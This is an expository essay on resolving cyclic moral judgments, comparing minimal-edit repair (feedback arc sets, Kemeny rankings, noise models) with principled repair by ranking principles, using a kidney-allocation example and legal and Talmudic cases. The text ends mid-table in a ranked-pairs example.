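# Minimal-edit and principled repair of cyclic moral judgments

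## Cyclic moral judgments and the two ways to break them

Someone who compares moral options two at a time can end up with a cycle of judgments, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Each verdict may look sensible on its own, but no ranking of the three options agrees with all three verdicts, so anyone who wants a ranking has to give up at least one. One way to choose is to give up as few verdicts as possible. Another is to give up the verdicts that rest on the least important principle.

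The problem matters in practice because researchers who want an automated system to follow human values usually collect verdicts of this kind. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, mention work on automated vehicles, food banks, kidney allocation and the answers of language models. In each case, a researcher gathers many comparisons and fits a model to them. If the comparisons form a cycle, a model that ranks the options cannot reproduce them all.

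A pairwise judgment is a verdict that one of two options is morally better than the other. A ranking puts all the options in a single order from best to worst. Transitivity requires that whenever A is better than B, A is also better than everything that B beats. A cycle is a chain of pairwise judgments that leads back to its starting option. A judgment graph shows a person's judgments, with a point for each option and an arrow from the better option to the worse one in each judged pair. A cycle appears in the graph as a loop that follows the arrows.

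If a person has judged every pair and declared no ties, a ranking that agrees with all the judgments exists exactly when the graph has no cycle. A cycle rules out a ranking because any ranking can be written as scores, higher for better, and a cycle would require score(A) > score(B) > score(C) > score(A), which is impossible. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, use this as a minimal test of whether a language model weighs moral values against each other, since choices that fit no ranking cannot have come from picking the less wrong option each time.

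If every pair of options has a verdict, any cycle longer than three options contains a three-option cycle. A longer cycle starts with some x over y and y over z. If z beats x, those three options already form a cycle. If x beats z, leaving out y gives a cycle one option shorter. Repeating this step eventually produces a three-option cycle.

### How a careful person ends up in a cycle

Cycles can come from applying sensible rules correctly, as well as from careless answers. Katz and Sandroni (2016), in *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes*, give an example from criminal law. A man would suffer serious burns to save a treasured manuscript from a burning building. He would also rather help with a bank robbery than suffer serious burns, and if gangsters threaten to burn him, the defence of duress covers him. If they threaten only the manuscript, he has no such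 defence, and because he is law-abiding, he gives up the manuscript rather than help with the robbery. So he chooses burns over losing the manuscript, the robbery over burns, and losing the manuscript over the robbery. These choices form a cycle even though his own preferences are consistent and he applies the law correctly each time.

The trouble arises because the excuse for the robbery depends on the alternative. Katz and Sandroni prove that the law is guaranteed never to lead a rational, law-abiding person into a cycle if and only if it amounts to a fixed ranking of all options, with an obligation to take the highest one available. They argue that no feasible legal system works this way. In the manuscript case, two of the three links come from the man's own tastes and only one from the law, so it is not quite a cycle of moral judgments. But a cycle can arise in the same way for anyone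 whose principles bear on some pairs of options and not others.

Interviews suggest that people bring different considerations to different pairs. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which twenty members of the American public said which of two patients should get a kidney, and why. Some favored patients who had waited longer because they saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, and others because they thought it fair. Some held past irresponsible conduct against a patient, while others thought it should not count. Participants also usually disregarded some differences between the two patients, and several ignored a difference in something they cared about because it was small.

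That last habit is enough to produce a cycle. A judge might ignore a one-year gap in waiting time and decide such cases by the number of dependents. Suppose patient X has waited six years and has no dependents, Y has waited five years and has one, and Z has waited four years and has two. The judge puts Y before X and Z before Y because of the dependents. But X has waited two years longer than Z, which is too much to ignore, so the judge puts X before Z. Keswani and colleagues gave each participant only three unrelated pairs, which could not have revealed such a cycle. Their interviews therefore suggest that people have each of these habits, but don't show how often people combine them this way.

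Holding several principles does not by itself make a person's judgments cyclic. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, report that intuitive judgments can balance conflicting moral values and remain consistent. If each principle gives an option a fixed number of points regardless of the alternative, adding the points ranks the options. A cycle can arise only if the force of some consideration depends on the other option in the pair.

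### Four patients and one kidney

One kidney is available for four patients. A, B and C are local and have waited six, five and four years. D comes from another region, and nobody can compare his waiting time with theirs. A's drunk driving destroyed D's kidneys. A judge compares the patients two at a time and gives a reason for each verdict:

| Judgment | Principle |
|---|---|
| A over B | longer wait first |
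| B over C | longer wait first |
| A over C | longer wait first |
| B over D | local patients first |
| C over D | local patients first |
| D over A | a wrongdoer does not go before his victim |

These six judgments contain three cycles:

- A over B, B over D, D over A
- A over C, C over D, D over A
- A over B, B over C, C over D, D over A

None of the six judgments looks like a mistake. A's crime gives D a complaint against A specifically, and the judge sees no reason why it should also rank B and C above A, who never harmed them. A different judge might count the crash against A in every comparison and put him behind B and C as well, and that judge need not have a cycle.

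Locality and wrongdoing both bear on the choice between A and D. Locality alone would favour A, because A is local and D is not, but the judge put D first and so ranked wrongdoing above locality. The six verdicts do not settle where waiting time ranks. It decides the pairs among A, B and C, where the other two principles do not apply, and it plays no part in any pair that includes D, so the judge has never had to choose between a longer wait and either of the other principles.

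Real policy-makers face a larger version of the same task. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which designs kidney allocation policy in the United States, asked the transplant community how to prioritise patients' attributes relative to each other in a redesigned policy. The exercise, described in OPTN (2022), used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which turns comparisons between criteria into weights. The judge of the four patients, by contrast, has ranked patients directly, without first deciding how much each criterion should count.

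### Two repairs, and a tie

Minimal-edit repair removes the cycles by reversing the fewest judgments, or the set with the smallest total weight if the judgments are weighted. Principled repair ranks the principles and removes the cycles by giving up the judgments that are based on the lowest-ranked principle.

Counting reversals gives no answer in the simplest case. Take three options and three judgments, x over y, y over z and z over x, and suppose that nothing else is known. Reversing any one of them leaves a ranking:

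| Judgment reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| x over y | y, z, x |
| y over z | z, x, y |
| z over x | x, y, z |

Each of these rankings disagrees with one judgment, and the three remaining orders (x, z, y; y, x, z; z, y, x) disagree with two, so three repairs tie for first place. A cleverer method of counting can't break the tie. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x gives the same three judgments, so their pattern provides no reason to treat any of them differently from the other two. At least one judgment must be dropped, but we can't tell from the judgments alone which one is mistaken, or whether any is.

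*Ranking Ranking Rules* (Medina, Naeh and Segal, 2013) studies the same pattern in law, where three rules each settle a different pair of outcomes. Any two of the rules are consistent, but all three together produce a cycle. The paper's remedy is to rank the rules and apply them in that order, skipping any verdict that conflicts with what the earlier rules imply. The last of the three rules is always skipped, so the six possible orders produce only three rankings of the outcomes, the same three as in the table. Medina and colleagues state that the order of the rules has to come from some normative theory, and it thus requires information that the rules do not contain.

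One could also break the tie by asking the judge how confident he is in each verdict and weighting the verdicts by his answers. Minimal-edit repair could then choose among the tied options, but these weights too come from outside the three judgments. Confidence also differs from moral importance. A person may be quite sure that one patient has waited longer and much less sure that waiting should matter.

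### Slips and standing conflicts

Which outside information is relevant depends on what went wrong, if anything did. The judge may have a real ranking in mind and sometimes misreport it because of haste, mood or a misread file. Psychologists formalize this idea in the weak utility model. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* describes the model as treating a person's choices as noisy reflections of one underlying transitive preference. In the version that Wasson and colleagues test, at least half of the choices on every pair must follow the fixed order. Slater (1961) had already treated each answer in a series of comparisons as a separate choice, open to chance, and therefore counted inconsistent answers, where earlier work had counted three-option cycles. That makes sense if slips are the cause, because a single slip can create several cycles.

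People sometimes change their answer when asked the same moral question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, repeating some of the pairs. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 participants, people gave their own usual answer about 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs and at least 99 per cent on three easy ones.

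Error rates of this size produce a fair number of cycles. Suppose the true order is x, y, z and the person errs on each pair independently with probability ε. A cycle appears if the person errs only on x and z, which has probability ε(1 − ε)², or errs on both other pairs but gets x and z right, which has probability ε²(1 − ε). The total is ε(1 − ε), which is about 11 per cent at an error rate of 13 per cent and about 1 per cent at an error rate of 1 per cent. The 11 per cent figure is probably too high for most real triples, because the best and worst of three options tend to be easier to tell apart than neighbours. Even so, one cycle among close calls, from a person asked only once, is weak evidence of anything more than random error.

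The Overcoming Bias post *Intransitivity Is Invisible* takes this thought much further in reply to the philosopher Larry Temkin, who argues that moral intuitions are commonly intransitive. The post argues that people's moral beliefs vary so much with culture, timing and the wording of the question that, if people can perceive moral truth at all, they do so very noisily. Nobody could therefore detect a fine detail such as intransitivity by consulting intuitions. This is a reasonable worry about a surprising intuition that surfaces once, but it has less force against a cycle that comes back every time with the same reasons, as it would for the man with the manuscript.

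The other reading is that the judge sincerely holds several conflicting principles and has made no mistake. Flanigan and Si call this internal pluralism. In their model, a person has several priorities, each of which ranks the possible decision rules consistently and carries its own authority. Their example is a runaway trolley that will hit either a thousand people or one's mother. Saving the most people and protecting one's family both matter a great deal, and the person may have no authoritative way to decide between them. Standard scoring models treat such conflict as noise around a single score.

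Unstable answers don't clearly show whether a cycle comes from slips or from a real conflict between principles. Boerstler and colleagues found that participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and that they wavered more when a fitted model gave the two patients similar scores. Slips in close calls would produce this pattern, but so would a real conflict, since a person torn between two principles also hesitates. Flanigan and Si warn that someone forced to answer in that state may answer arbitrarily. The random utility model captures an intermediate possibility, in which each choice follows a transitive ranking that the person draws at random from several. Boerstler and colleagues have some evidence that people's way of judging shifts between sessions. Models fitted to two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of possible pairs on average,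 compared with about 89 per cent for an artificial judge with a fixed policy.

Better evidence comes from whether the judge repeats his verdicts and how he defends them. If the judge of the four patients withdraws a verdict on a second look, it was probably a slip. If he gives the same six verdicts next week and defends each with the same principle, random error is a poor explanation, and he has a real conflict to resolve.

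The choice of repair depends on what caused the cycle. If the judge has a real ranking and makes occasional, equally likely mistakes, the repair should try to recover that ranking, and a ranking that requires fewer mistakes is more likely to be the right one. Principled repair can do harm in this case. Suppose the judge misread the file and a different driver injured D. Then the judgment D over A is a mistake, but a repair that gives wrongdoing top priority would keep it and discard sound judgments instead.

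If the judge meant every verdict, there is no hidden ranking to recover. The number of verdicts a repair reverses then measures how much of his record changes, but it is a poor guide to which principle should give way. He has to decide how much waiting time matters relative to locality and wrongdoing, a question he has not yet faced. He could also deny that moral betterness has to be transitive and leave his verdicts as they are, but he would still have to choose who gets the kidney.

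## Reversing the fewest judgments

A judge who suspects that his cycle comes from a slip or two will want to change as few verdicts as he can. In graph theory, the set of arrows he is looking for is called a minimum feedback arc set. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows that includes at least one from every cycle, so removing them all leaves a graph without cycles. A minimum feedback arc set has the fewest arrows possible or, if the arrows carry weights, the smallest total weight.

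Removing an arrow leaves two options uncompared, but a ranking has to compare them, so minimal-edit repair reverses arrows instead. Reversing a set of arrows can still leave a cycle if the set is larger than necessary. For example, removing all three arrows of the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x breaks it, but reversing all three gives y over x, z over y and x over z, which is also a cycle.

Reversing the arrows in a minimum set, instead of removing them, also eliminates every cycle. Once those arrows are removed, the graph has no cycle, so the options can be put in an order where every remaining arrow points from an earlier option to a later one. If a removed arrow also pointed from earlier to later, the judge could put it back without creating a cycle, and the set would not have been the smallest. So every removed arrow points backwards, and reversing it makes it agree with the order.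 In *A fast and effective heuristic for the feedback arc set problem*, Eades, Lin and Smyth define a feedback arc set by reversal rather than removal, and the smallest sets are the same under both definitions.

The essay *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* applies this idea to a single agent who may have left some pairs unjudged. It counts each deleted or added arrow as one edit and looks for the complete rankings that need the fewest edits. It proves that the arrows deleted to reach such a ranking always form a minimum feedback arc set.

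For the four kidney patients the search is short. D over A is the only judgment that lies on all three cycles, so reversing it is the only repair that changes a single verdict. The result is A, B, C, D. A gets the kidney, and his victim goes to the bottom of the list. A judge who wants to keep D ahead of A has to reverse at least two other verdicts, and he can do it with two in three ways:

| Ranking | Judgments reversed |
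|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D over A |
| D, A, B, C | B over D, C over D |
| B, C, D, A | A over B, A over C |
| B, D, A, C | A over B, C over D |

### Several judges

The same idea works for a panel. The Kemeny ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements with the judges' verdicts, summed over all judges and all pairs.

Finding a Kemeny ranking requires only the majority margins. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (Zwicker, 2018) defines the margin of one option over another as the number of voters who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other. Suppose six of nine judges prefer x to y. A ranking with x above y contradicts three judges on this pair, and a ranking with y above x contradicts six. Going against the majority therefore adds three disagreements, which is the margin. Reversing a minimum feedback arc set in the graph of majority verdicts, with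 the margins as weights, thus produces a Kemeny ranking.

Say that four of the nine judges rank the options x, y, z, three rank them y, z, x, and two rank them z, x, y. No judge is inconsistent, but the majorities form a cycle:

| Majority judgment | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| y over z | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| z over x | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Reversing z over x adds the fewest disagreements, because a single vote decided that judgment. The resulting ranking is x, y, z, with 10 disagreements in total, compared with 12 for y, z, x and 14 for z, x, y. If a lone judge has judged each pair once, every margin is one vote, so his Kemeny ranking is the ranking that reverses the fewest verdicts.

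### Why the fewest reversals might recover the truth

The main defence of this rule is statistical and goes back to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who treated votes as fallible judgments about what is best for society. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits him with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. According to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, Condorcet's own way of breaking cycles gave consistent results only for three options, and Young showed that applying the idea correctly leads to Kemeny's rankings.

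The argument assumes that there is a true ranking, that each verdict is wrong with the same probability ε < 1/2, and that errors on different pairs are independent.

Suppose a ranking disagrees with d of the N verdicts. If that ranking were the truth, the judge would have made d errors and got N − d pairs right, so the probability of exactly this record is

(1 − ε)^(N − d) × ε^d = (1 − ε)^N × (ε / (1 − ε))^d.

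The first factor on the right is the same for every ranking. The fraction ε / (1 − ε) is less than one, so each additional disagreement makes the record less probable. The record is therefore most probable under the ranking with the fewest disagreements. If all rankings were equally plausible beforehand, that ranking is also the most likely to be true.

With an error rate of 0.2, the fraction is 0.2 / 0.8, so each extra disagreement divides the probability by four. For the six verdicts on the kidney patients, the 24 possible rankings divide up as follows:

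| Disagreements | Rankings | Probability of the six verdicts under each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0655 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.0164 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.0041 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0003 |

Even if every assumption holds, the ranking A, B, C, D is a rather weak best guess. It is four times as likely as any rival, but it has 23 rivals, and if all 24 rankings started out equally plausible, the probability that it is correct is only about 31 per cent. There is a 35 per cent chance that D belongs ahead of A, which would mean the judge was right about the one verdict the repair reverses.

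The judge also has only one kidney to give, so who comes first matters more to them than the whole order. Young points out that the Borda count, which scores each option by the number of comparisons it wins, sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, cite proofs that the option most likely to be best stands first in some Kemeny ranking when errors are very rare, and has the highest Borda score when verdicts are barely better than coin tosses. A and B have two wins each, so Borda can't separate them. At an error rate of 0.2, the calculation above gives A a 51 per cent chance of being the best candidate and B 29 per cent.

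The standard version of this noise model is Mallows' model. As Elkind and Shah describe it, a voter compares each pair independently, and if his answers contain a cycle, he discards them all and starts again until they form a ranking. The kidney judge's six verdicts contain a cycle, so they could never have occurred under that model. The calculation above leaves out the restart and so allows cyclic answers.

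Elkind and Shah allow the truth itself to contain cycles, because people often compare options on several criteria at once. If every pattern of six verdicts could be the truth, and each verdict is more likely right than wrong, the most likely truth is the pattern the judge reported, cycles included. The case for repair therefore depends on assuming that the truth is a ranking, which the data cannot establish. In this model an option counts as best only if it truly beats every other. At an error rate of 0.2, the probability of being best is 12.8 per cent each for A and B and 3.2 per cent each for C and D, which leaves a 68 per cent probability that no option is best.

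### When errors share a cause

The other two assumptions also look doubtful for moral judgments. A misread file or a stray keystroke might affect one pair at random, but applying a principle inconsistently affects every pair to which the principle is relevant.

Suppose the judge's true ranking is D, A, B, C. When he is tired, he falls back on the rule that local patients come first, so he puts both B and C ahead of D. He still holds firmly that a wrongdoer should not go before his victim. If this lapse happens with probability 0.2 and always affects both verdicts, they are either both right or both wrong. The other four verdicts still go wrong independently, each with probability 0.2.

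Under the ranking D, A, B, C, the record requires one lapse and four correct verdicts, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8^4, or about 0.082. Under A, B, C, D, it requires no lapse, three correct verdicts and one slip on D over A, which has the same probability, 0.8 × 0.8^3 × 0.2. Two reversals are now as likely as one because a single lapse accounts for both, so counting reversals no longer shows which ranking is more likely. If the judge gives in to locality more often than one time in five, D, A, B, C becomes the better guess.

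Error rates also differ from pair to pair, as the gap that Boerstler and colleagues found between controversial and easy kidney cases suggests. If the rates are known, the most likely ranking is the one that minimises the total weight of the reversed verdicts, where a verdict with error rate ε has the weight log((1 − ε) / ε). Reversing a verdict that the judge hardly ever gets wrong therefore adds a lot to the total.

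For the four patients, this can change the result. If the error rate stays at 0.2 for the other five verdicts, each multiplies the odds by four, and two together multiply them by 16. If the judge gets D over A wrong less than one time in 17, the odds in favour of that verdict exceed 16 to 1, and reversing two of the other verdicts becomes the more probable repair. One in 17 lies between the error rates that Boerstler and colleagues observed for easy and for controversial pairs. A judge could estimate such rates by answering each question many times, but this would measure only his consistency, and prejudiced answers can be very consistent.

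### Ties and computing time

Even when the assumptions hold, minimal-edit repair may not have a unique answer. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* counts the rankings tied for the fewest reversals in every possible graph with up to five options. The average number of tied rankings rises from about 2.6 with three options to 9.4 with five, and the share of graphs with a unique answer falls from 28 to 10 per cent.

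These figures overstate the problem for a judge who has compared every pair. Most of the graphs counted leave some pairs unjudged or judged in both directions, and a missing verdict can often go either way without requiring more reversals. If a judge decides all six pairs among four options, there are 64 possible patterns, and 40 of them contain a cycle. Of those, 24 have the same shape as the kidney case and a single smallest repair. The other 16 consist of a three-option cycle with the fourth option above or below it, and each has three equally small repairs.

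The essay also checks whether the repair preserves groups of options that are already consistently ordered and that no other option could join without creating a cycle. On average, the repairs that reverse the fewest judgments almost always preserve these groups (about 97 per cent of the time with five options), but with four or more options there are graphs in which they preserve none. In the kidney case, D and A form such a group, since adding B or C creates a cycle, and the repair reverses the one judgment between them. The essay shows that the repair can also fail to preserve larger groups.

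Finding the answer can also take a very long time. Zwicker credits Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick with the 1989 proof that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Twenty options can be ranked in more than two quintillion ways. Methods that work through subsets of the options need to consider only about a million subsets, but that number doubles with every option added. Computing time is not a concern for one judge ranking a dozen patients, but it can be a problem for someone ranking thousands of options.

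Zwicker traces all the computational difficulty to the cycles. He splits the margins into a cyclic part, which runs round loops with equal strength and which no set of scores can represent, and a remainder that consists of differences between scores. For the nine judges, the margins round the loop are 3, 5 and 1. The cyclic part is their average, 3 on each arrow, which leaves 0, 2 and −2. Scores of 2 for x, 2 for y and 0 for z produce exactly these differences. If the cyclic part is zero, Kemeny's rule agrees with the Borda count, which takes little more than addition to compute.

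With large graphs, people therefore settle for a good repair in place of the best one. The greedy method of Eades and colleagues fills the ranking from both ends:

1. If no remaining option beats a given option, put it in the next free place at the top.
2. If an option beats none of the remaining options, put it in the next free place at the bottom.
3. If there is no option of either kind, take the one with the largest surplus of outgoing over incoming arrows and put it in the next free place at the top.

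Once an option has a place, it is removed from the graph and the steps start again. Steps 1 and 2 reverse no judgments, because every option on a cycle has at least one arrow coming in and one going out. Step 3 reverses any arrows that still point at the chosen option.

Suppose we add a fifth patient, E, whom the judge puts below the other four. E wins no comparisons, so the method places E last. Among the other four, each patient wins at least one comparison and loses at least one, so the method picks a patient with the largest surplus. A and B each have two wins and one loss, a surplus of one, while C and D each have a deficit of one. If the method picks A, it reverses D over A. B then beats both C and D, and C beats D, so the result is A, B, C, D, E with one reversal. If the method picks B, it reverses A over B. This leaves a cycle of A over C, C over D and D over A, which requires a second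 reversal whichever patient comes next.

So an arbitrary choice between A and B decides whether the method finds the best repair. Eades and colleagues give a good bound on the number of reversals, though not the best possible one. With m arrows and n options, the method never reverses more than m/2 − n/6 arrows, which allows two reversals for the original four patients. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of arrows, which makes the method attractive to anyone with a very large set of comparisons, including people who train language models.

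### Cancelling votes in place of reversing them

*The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) treats the votes in a cycle as a collective tie instead of choosing which to reverse. Every vote for an option in a cycle is matched by a vote against it, so, according to the paper, there is no principled way to say that any of the options is preferred to another. The method removes whole cycles of votes and derives the group's preferences from the remaining votes. Removing the plain cycle of x, y and z leaves no votes, so the method gives no preference among the three. That seems more honest than choosing one of three tied repairs.

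When cycles overlap, the order of cancellation matters. Atkinson and colleagues show that cancelling as few votes as possible is also NP-hard and can give contradictory answers. In their example, with eight options and twelve votes, the two smallest cancellations remove six votes each, but one leaves option 1 above option 3 and the other leaves 3 above 1. They therefore cancel as many votes as possible. Different ways of doing this may leave different preferences, but never opposite ones, so the method can keep every preference that survives in at least one of them. The result is unique and quick to compute, though it may leave some options unranked.

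In the kidney case, all three cycles include D over A, which is a single vote, so the method can cancel only one cycle. The longest cycle is A over B, B over C, C over D, D over A. Removing those four votes leaves A over C and B over D. The judge learns that C and D should not get the kidney but gets no help choosing between A and B.

Atkinson and colleagues show that cancelling the most votes and reversing the fewest are closely related problems. Kemeny's rule gives a ranking one penalty point for each vote it contradicts, however far apart it places the two options. Suppose instead that each option gets a score, and that a vote for i over j adds no penalty if i scores at least one point more than j. The penalty rises by one for every point by which i's lead falls short of that. Finding the scores with the smallest total penalty is then the dual of finding the largest cancellation, so the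 two problems have the same optimal value. For the four patients, that value is four. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D give a penalty of four, all of it from the vote for D over A. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 also give a penalty of four, and they tie A with B and C with D.

Cancellation makes sense for anonymous voters, whose votes are interchangeable, but it's harder to defend for a judge who has given his reasons. In the kidney case, it discards the judgments A over B and B over C but keeps A over C, although all three rest on waiting time. Nothing about the crash or D's region suggests that a one-year difference in waiting time should stop mattering while a two-year difference still counts.

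### Reasons and bystanders

Both methods use only the arrows. Minimal-edit repair would reverse the judge's verdict that D comes ahead of A whether he reached it by tossing a coin or because A destroyed D's kidneys. Weights can supply some of the missing information, but somebody has to decide what they measure. A reader of niplav's early draft on minimal edits, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, objected that repairs to human preferences should take account of people's meta-preferences (preferences about which of their preferences should prevail) rather than simply making the easiest changes. The suggestions in the comments include forbidding certain edits or penalizing them more heavily. Ranked pairs, a voting rule that accepts majorities from the strongest to the weakest, also requires someone to specify which judgments are strong.

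Without such information, the outcome depends on who else is on the list. If C is removed, the judge has three verdicts, A over B, B over D and D over A. Reversing any one of them removes the cycle, and two of these three smallest repairs keep D ahead of A. When C is included, the only smallest repair puts D behind A. Yet C had nothing to do with the crash, and including him gives the judge no new information about what A owes D.

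Each additional patient like B and C increases the number of reversals needed to keep D over A. Such a patient is local and has waited less time than A, so the judge places them below A and above D. No ranking with D ahead of A can satisfy both verdicts, so keeping D over A requires at least one reversal per bystander, while giving it up requires only one in total. With ten bystanders on the list, reversing the fewest judgments means making that one reversal instead of at least ten, which places A above D, the man A injured.

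## Giving up the judgments that rest on the weakest principle

If a judge thinks that ten strangers on the waiting list have no bearing on what A owes D, he needs to protect that verdict however many other verdicts conflict with it. He can do this by ranking his principles.

Medina and colleagues propose a method for legal rules that works the same way for moral principles. A rule may decide the order of one pair or many. For example, "Local patients first" puts A, B and C ahead of D.

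1. Accept all the verdicts of the highest-ranked rule.
2. Go to the next rule and discard any of its verdicts that contradict the accepted ones, either directly or through a chain. (Once x over y and y over z are in, z over x is out.)
3. Accept the rest of that rule's verdicts, unless some of them together would complete a cycle with the accepted ones. Leave those out.
4. Go on until there are no rules left.

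Step 3 can leave some items unranked against each other. Suppose the top rule puts p over q, the next puts r over s, and the last puts both q and s over both p and r. Two of the last rule's verdicts, q over p and s over r, contradict the higher rules and are dropped. Either of the other two, q over r or s over p, would fit on its own, but together they complete a loop of p over q, q over r, r over s and s over p. Nothing favours one over the other, so Medina and colleagues leave out both, and the judge ends up with two separate pairs instead of a complete ranking. They show that the procedure always gives a complete ranking if each rule settles a single pair, every pair has a rule and no two rules tie.

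An option can win under the top rule and still not win overall. Suppose a judge holds x over y, y over z and z over x, with a separate rule behind each verdict, and ranks the rule for x over y highest, the rule for z over x second and the rule for y over z lowest. Giving up y over z leaves the order z, x, y. x finishes second because the top rule compares it only with y, and the second rule places z above it.

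A ranking of principles can be applied in rounds, with each principle in turn eliminating the options that lose under it. Manzini and Mariotti have formalized a procedure of this kind, and Medina and colleagues show that it can give a different answer from their own procedure, which eliminates judgments instead of options. Suppose the principles, from strongest to weakest, are x over y, y over z, and z over x. Eliminating options removes y in the first round. Because y is gone, z survives the second round, and x is removed in the third. The resulting order is z, x, y, which violates y over z and keeps z over x, although the judge ranked y over z higher. Eliminating judgments gives x, y, z, which violates only the weakest principle.

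### Temple offerings and a disputed title

Medina and colleagues trace their method to a medieval reading of the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate. The passage concerns the order in which priests in the Jerusalem temple should sacrifice three offerings: an animal given as a tithe, a bird brought as a sin-offering and a lamb brought as a burnt-offering. Three rules apply:

| Judgment | Rule |
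|---|---|
| bird over lamb | sin-offerings before burnt-offerings |
| tithe over bird | cattle (including lambs) before birds |
| lamb over tithe | among cattle, the ritually more important offering first |

In the translation published by Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the rabbis of Babylonia held that the tithe being a slaughtered animal mattered more than the other factors, and they ordered the offerings tithe, bird, lamb. Rashi, a French commentator who died in 1105, read this answer as a ranking of the rules. In Medina and colleagues' analysis, the rule about sin-offerings comes first because it derives from Scripture, and the rule about cattle comes second. Those two rules determine the whole order, so ritual importance is not needed to decide it.

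The ritual-importance rule would affect the order if someone also brought an ox as a peace-offering, which ranks between a burnt-offering and a tithe. The higher rules put both the ox and the tithe ahead of the bird, and the bird ahead of the lamb, but they don't rank the ox against the tithe. The ritual-importance rule puts the ox first, so the order becomes ox, tithe, bird, lamb. A low-ranked rule thus still decides any pair that the higher rules leave open, even after being overruled on other pairs.

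The rabbis of Palestine instead put the bird first, then the lamb, then the tithe, reasoning that the burnt-offering raised the standing of the bird brought with it. Ranking ritual importance above the kind of animal gives the same order, although that was not the reason they stated.

Medina and colleagues think the cycle arose by accident. The rule about sin-offerings originally covered only offerings brought together as a set, such as the bird and lamb a woman brought after childbirth, and the original question was probably whether the tithe came before or after the whole set. A later explanatory passage treated the three offerings as separate. The rabbis usually settled such conflicts by limiting each rule to its own kind of situation. A judge with a cycle might try that before ranking anything, since he may find that he never meant one of his principles to apply so broadly.

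Their modern example is a dispute over property. An owner sells something to a dealer, who resells it to a buyer acting in good faith but breaks his contract with the owner. Because of the breach, the owner may cancel the first sale and take the property back from the dealer. The dealer may cancel the second sale because he and the buyer made the same mistake about a substantial fact. But a buyer who paid in good faith keeps his title against the original owner. So the owner has a better claim than the dealer, the dealer has a better claim than the buyer, and the buyer has a better claim than the owner.

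If a court takes these disputes one at a time, the result depends on which it hears first. If it starts with the owner and the dealer, the owner cancels the first sale and then loses to the buyer. If it starts with the dealer and the buyer, the property goes back to the dealer and then to the owner. Ranking the rules makes the result the same whichever dispute comes first. If the protection of good-faith buyers ranks first and the rule about mistakes second, the parties rank dealer, buyer, owner, and the dealer keeps the property even though he broke his contract. If the rule about breach ranks second instead, the buyer keeps it.

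### The four patients again

There are six ways to rank waiting time, locality and wrongdoing, but they lead to only three rankings of the patients:

| Principles, highest first | Ranking | Judgments reversed |
|---|---|---|
| wrongdoing, waiting, locality | D, A, B, C | B over D, C over D |
| waiting, wrongdoing, locality | D, A, B, C | B over D, C over D |
| wrongdoing, locality, waiting | B, C, D, A | A over B, A over C |
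| any order with locality above wrongdoing | A, B, C, D | D over A |

By putting D ahead of A, the judge has ranked wrongdoing above locality. That rules out the ranking A, B, C, D, which reverses the fewest verdicts, so the two repairs disagree in this case wherever the judge puts waiting time. The judge's verdicts don't settle whether locality or waiting time comes last. If locality does, D gets the kidney. If waiting time does, B gets it, and D finishes third even though the top principle favours D.

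The ranking B, D, A, C also keeps D over A and reverses two verdicts, but no order of the principles produces it. It reverses one verdict about waiting time (A over B) and one about locality (C over D), while keeping other verdicts of both kinds.

Neither of the remaining rankings is fully satisfying. B, C, D, A puts the drunk driver, A, below B and C, whom he never harmed, because they come ahead of his victim, D, and D comes ahead of him. D, A, B, C puts D ahead of B only because A has waited longer than B, and it seems odd that A's six years on the list should help his victim. Knockout rounds would avoid these problems. If wrongdoing is applied first, it eliminates A. Locality then eliminates D and waiting time eliminates C, in either order, so B gets the kidney. A judge who has only one kidney to give and doesn't need a full ranking may well prefer this method.

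Adding more bystanders doesn't change D's place ahead of A. With ten local patients like B and C on the list, the order is D, A and then the ten if locality is the lowest principle, or the ten, D and then A if waiting time is. But who is on the list can still affect who gets the kidney. Without D, A gets it on waiting time alone. If D joins the list and waiting time is the lowest principle, B gets it instead.

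Medina and colleagues warn that a court could overturn a rule about two options by bringing in a third to create a cycle. They would allow this only if someone is likely to need all three ranked together. The kidney judge passes this test because all four patients want the same kidney. In their example of a case that fails, an injured person can claim medical costs from the government, which can recover the money from whoever caused the injury. The injurer has a settlement that entitles him to recover from the injured person. These claims form a circle, but no rule has to be given up because the parties can pay them one after another without ranking them, and the injured person cannot claim twice.

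### Ranking the verdicts by votes

Ranked pairs, the voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, works in much the same way. As *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) describes it, the method locks in majority verdicts from strongest to weakest and skips any that would create a cycle with those already locked in. But it measures strength by the size of each majority, not by the importance of anyone's reasons.

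Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-orderings*, work through an election that happens to contain the same six arrows as the kidney case:

| Majority verdict | Margin | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 11 | locks in |
| C over D | 9 | locks in |
| D over A | 7 | ignores |
| B over C | 5 | locks in |
| B over D | 3 | locks in |
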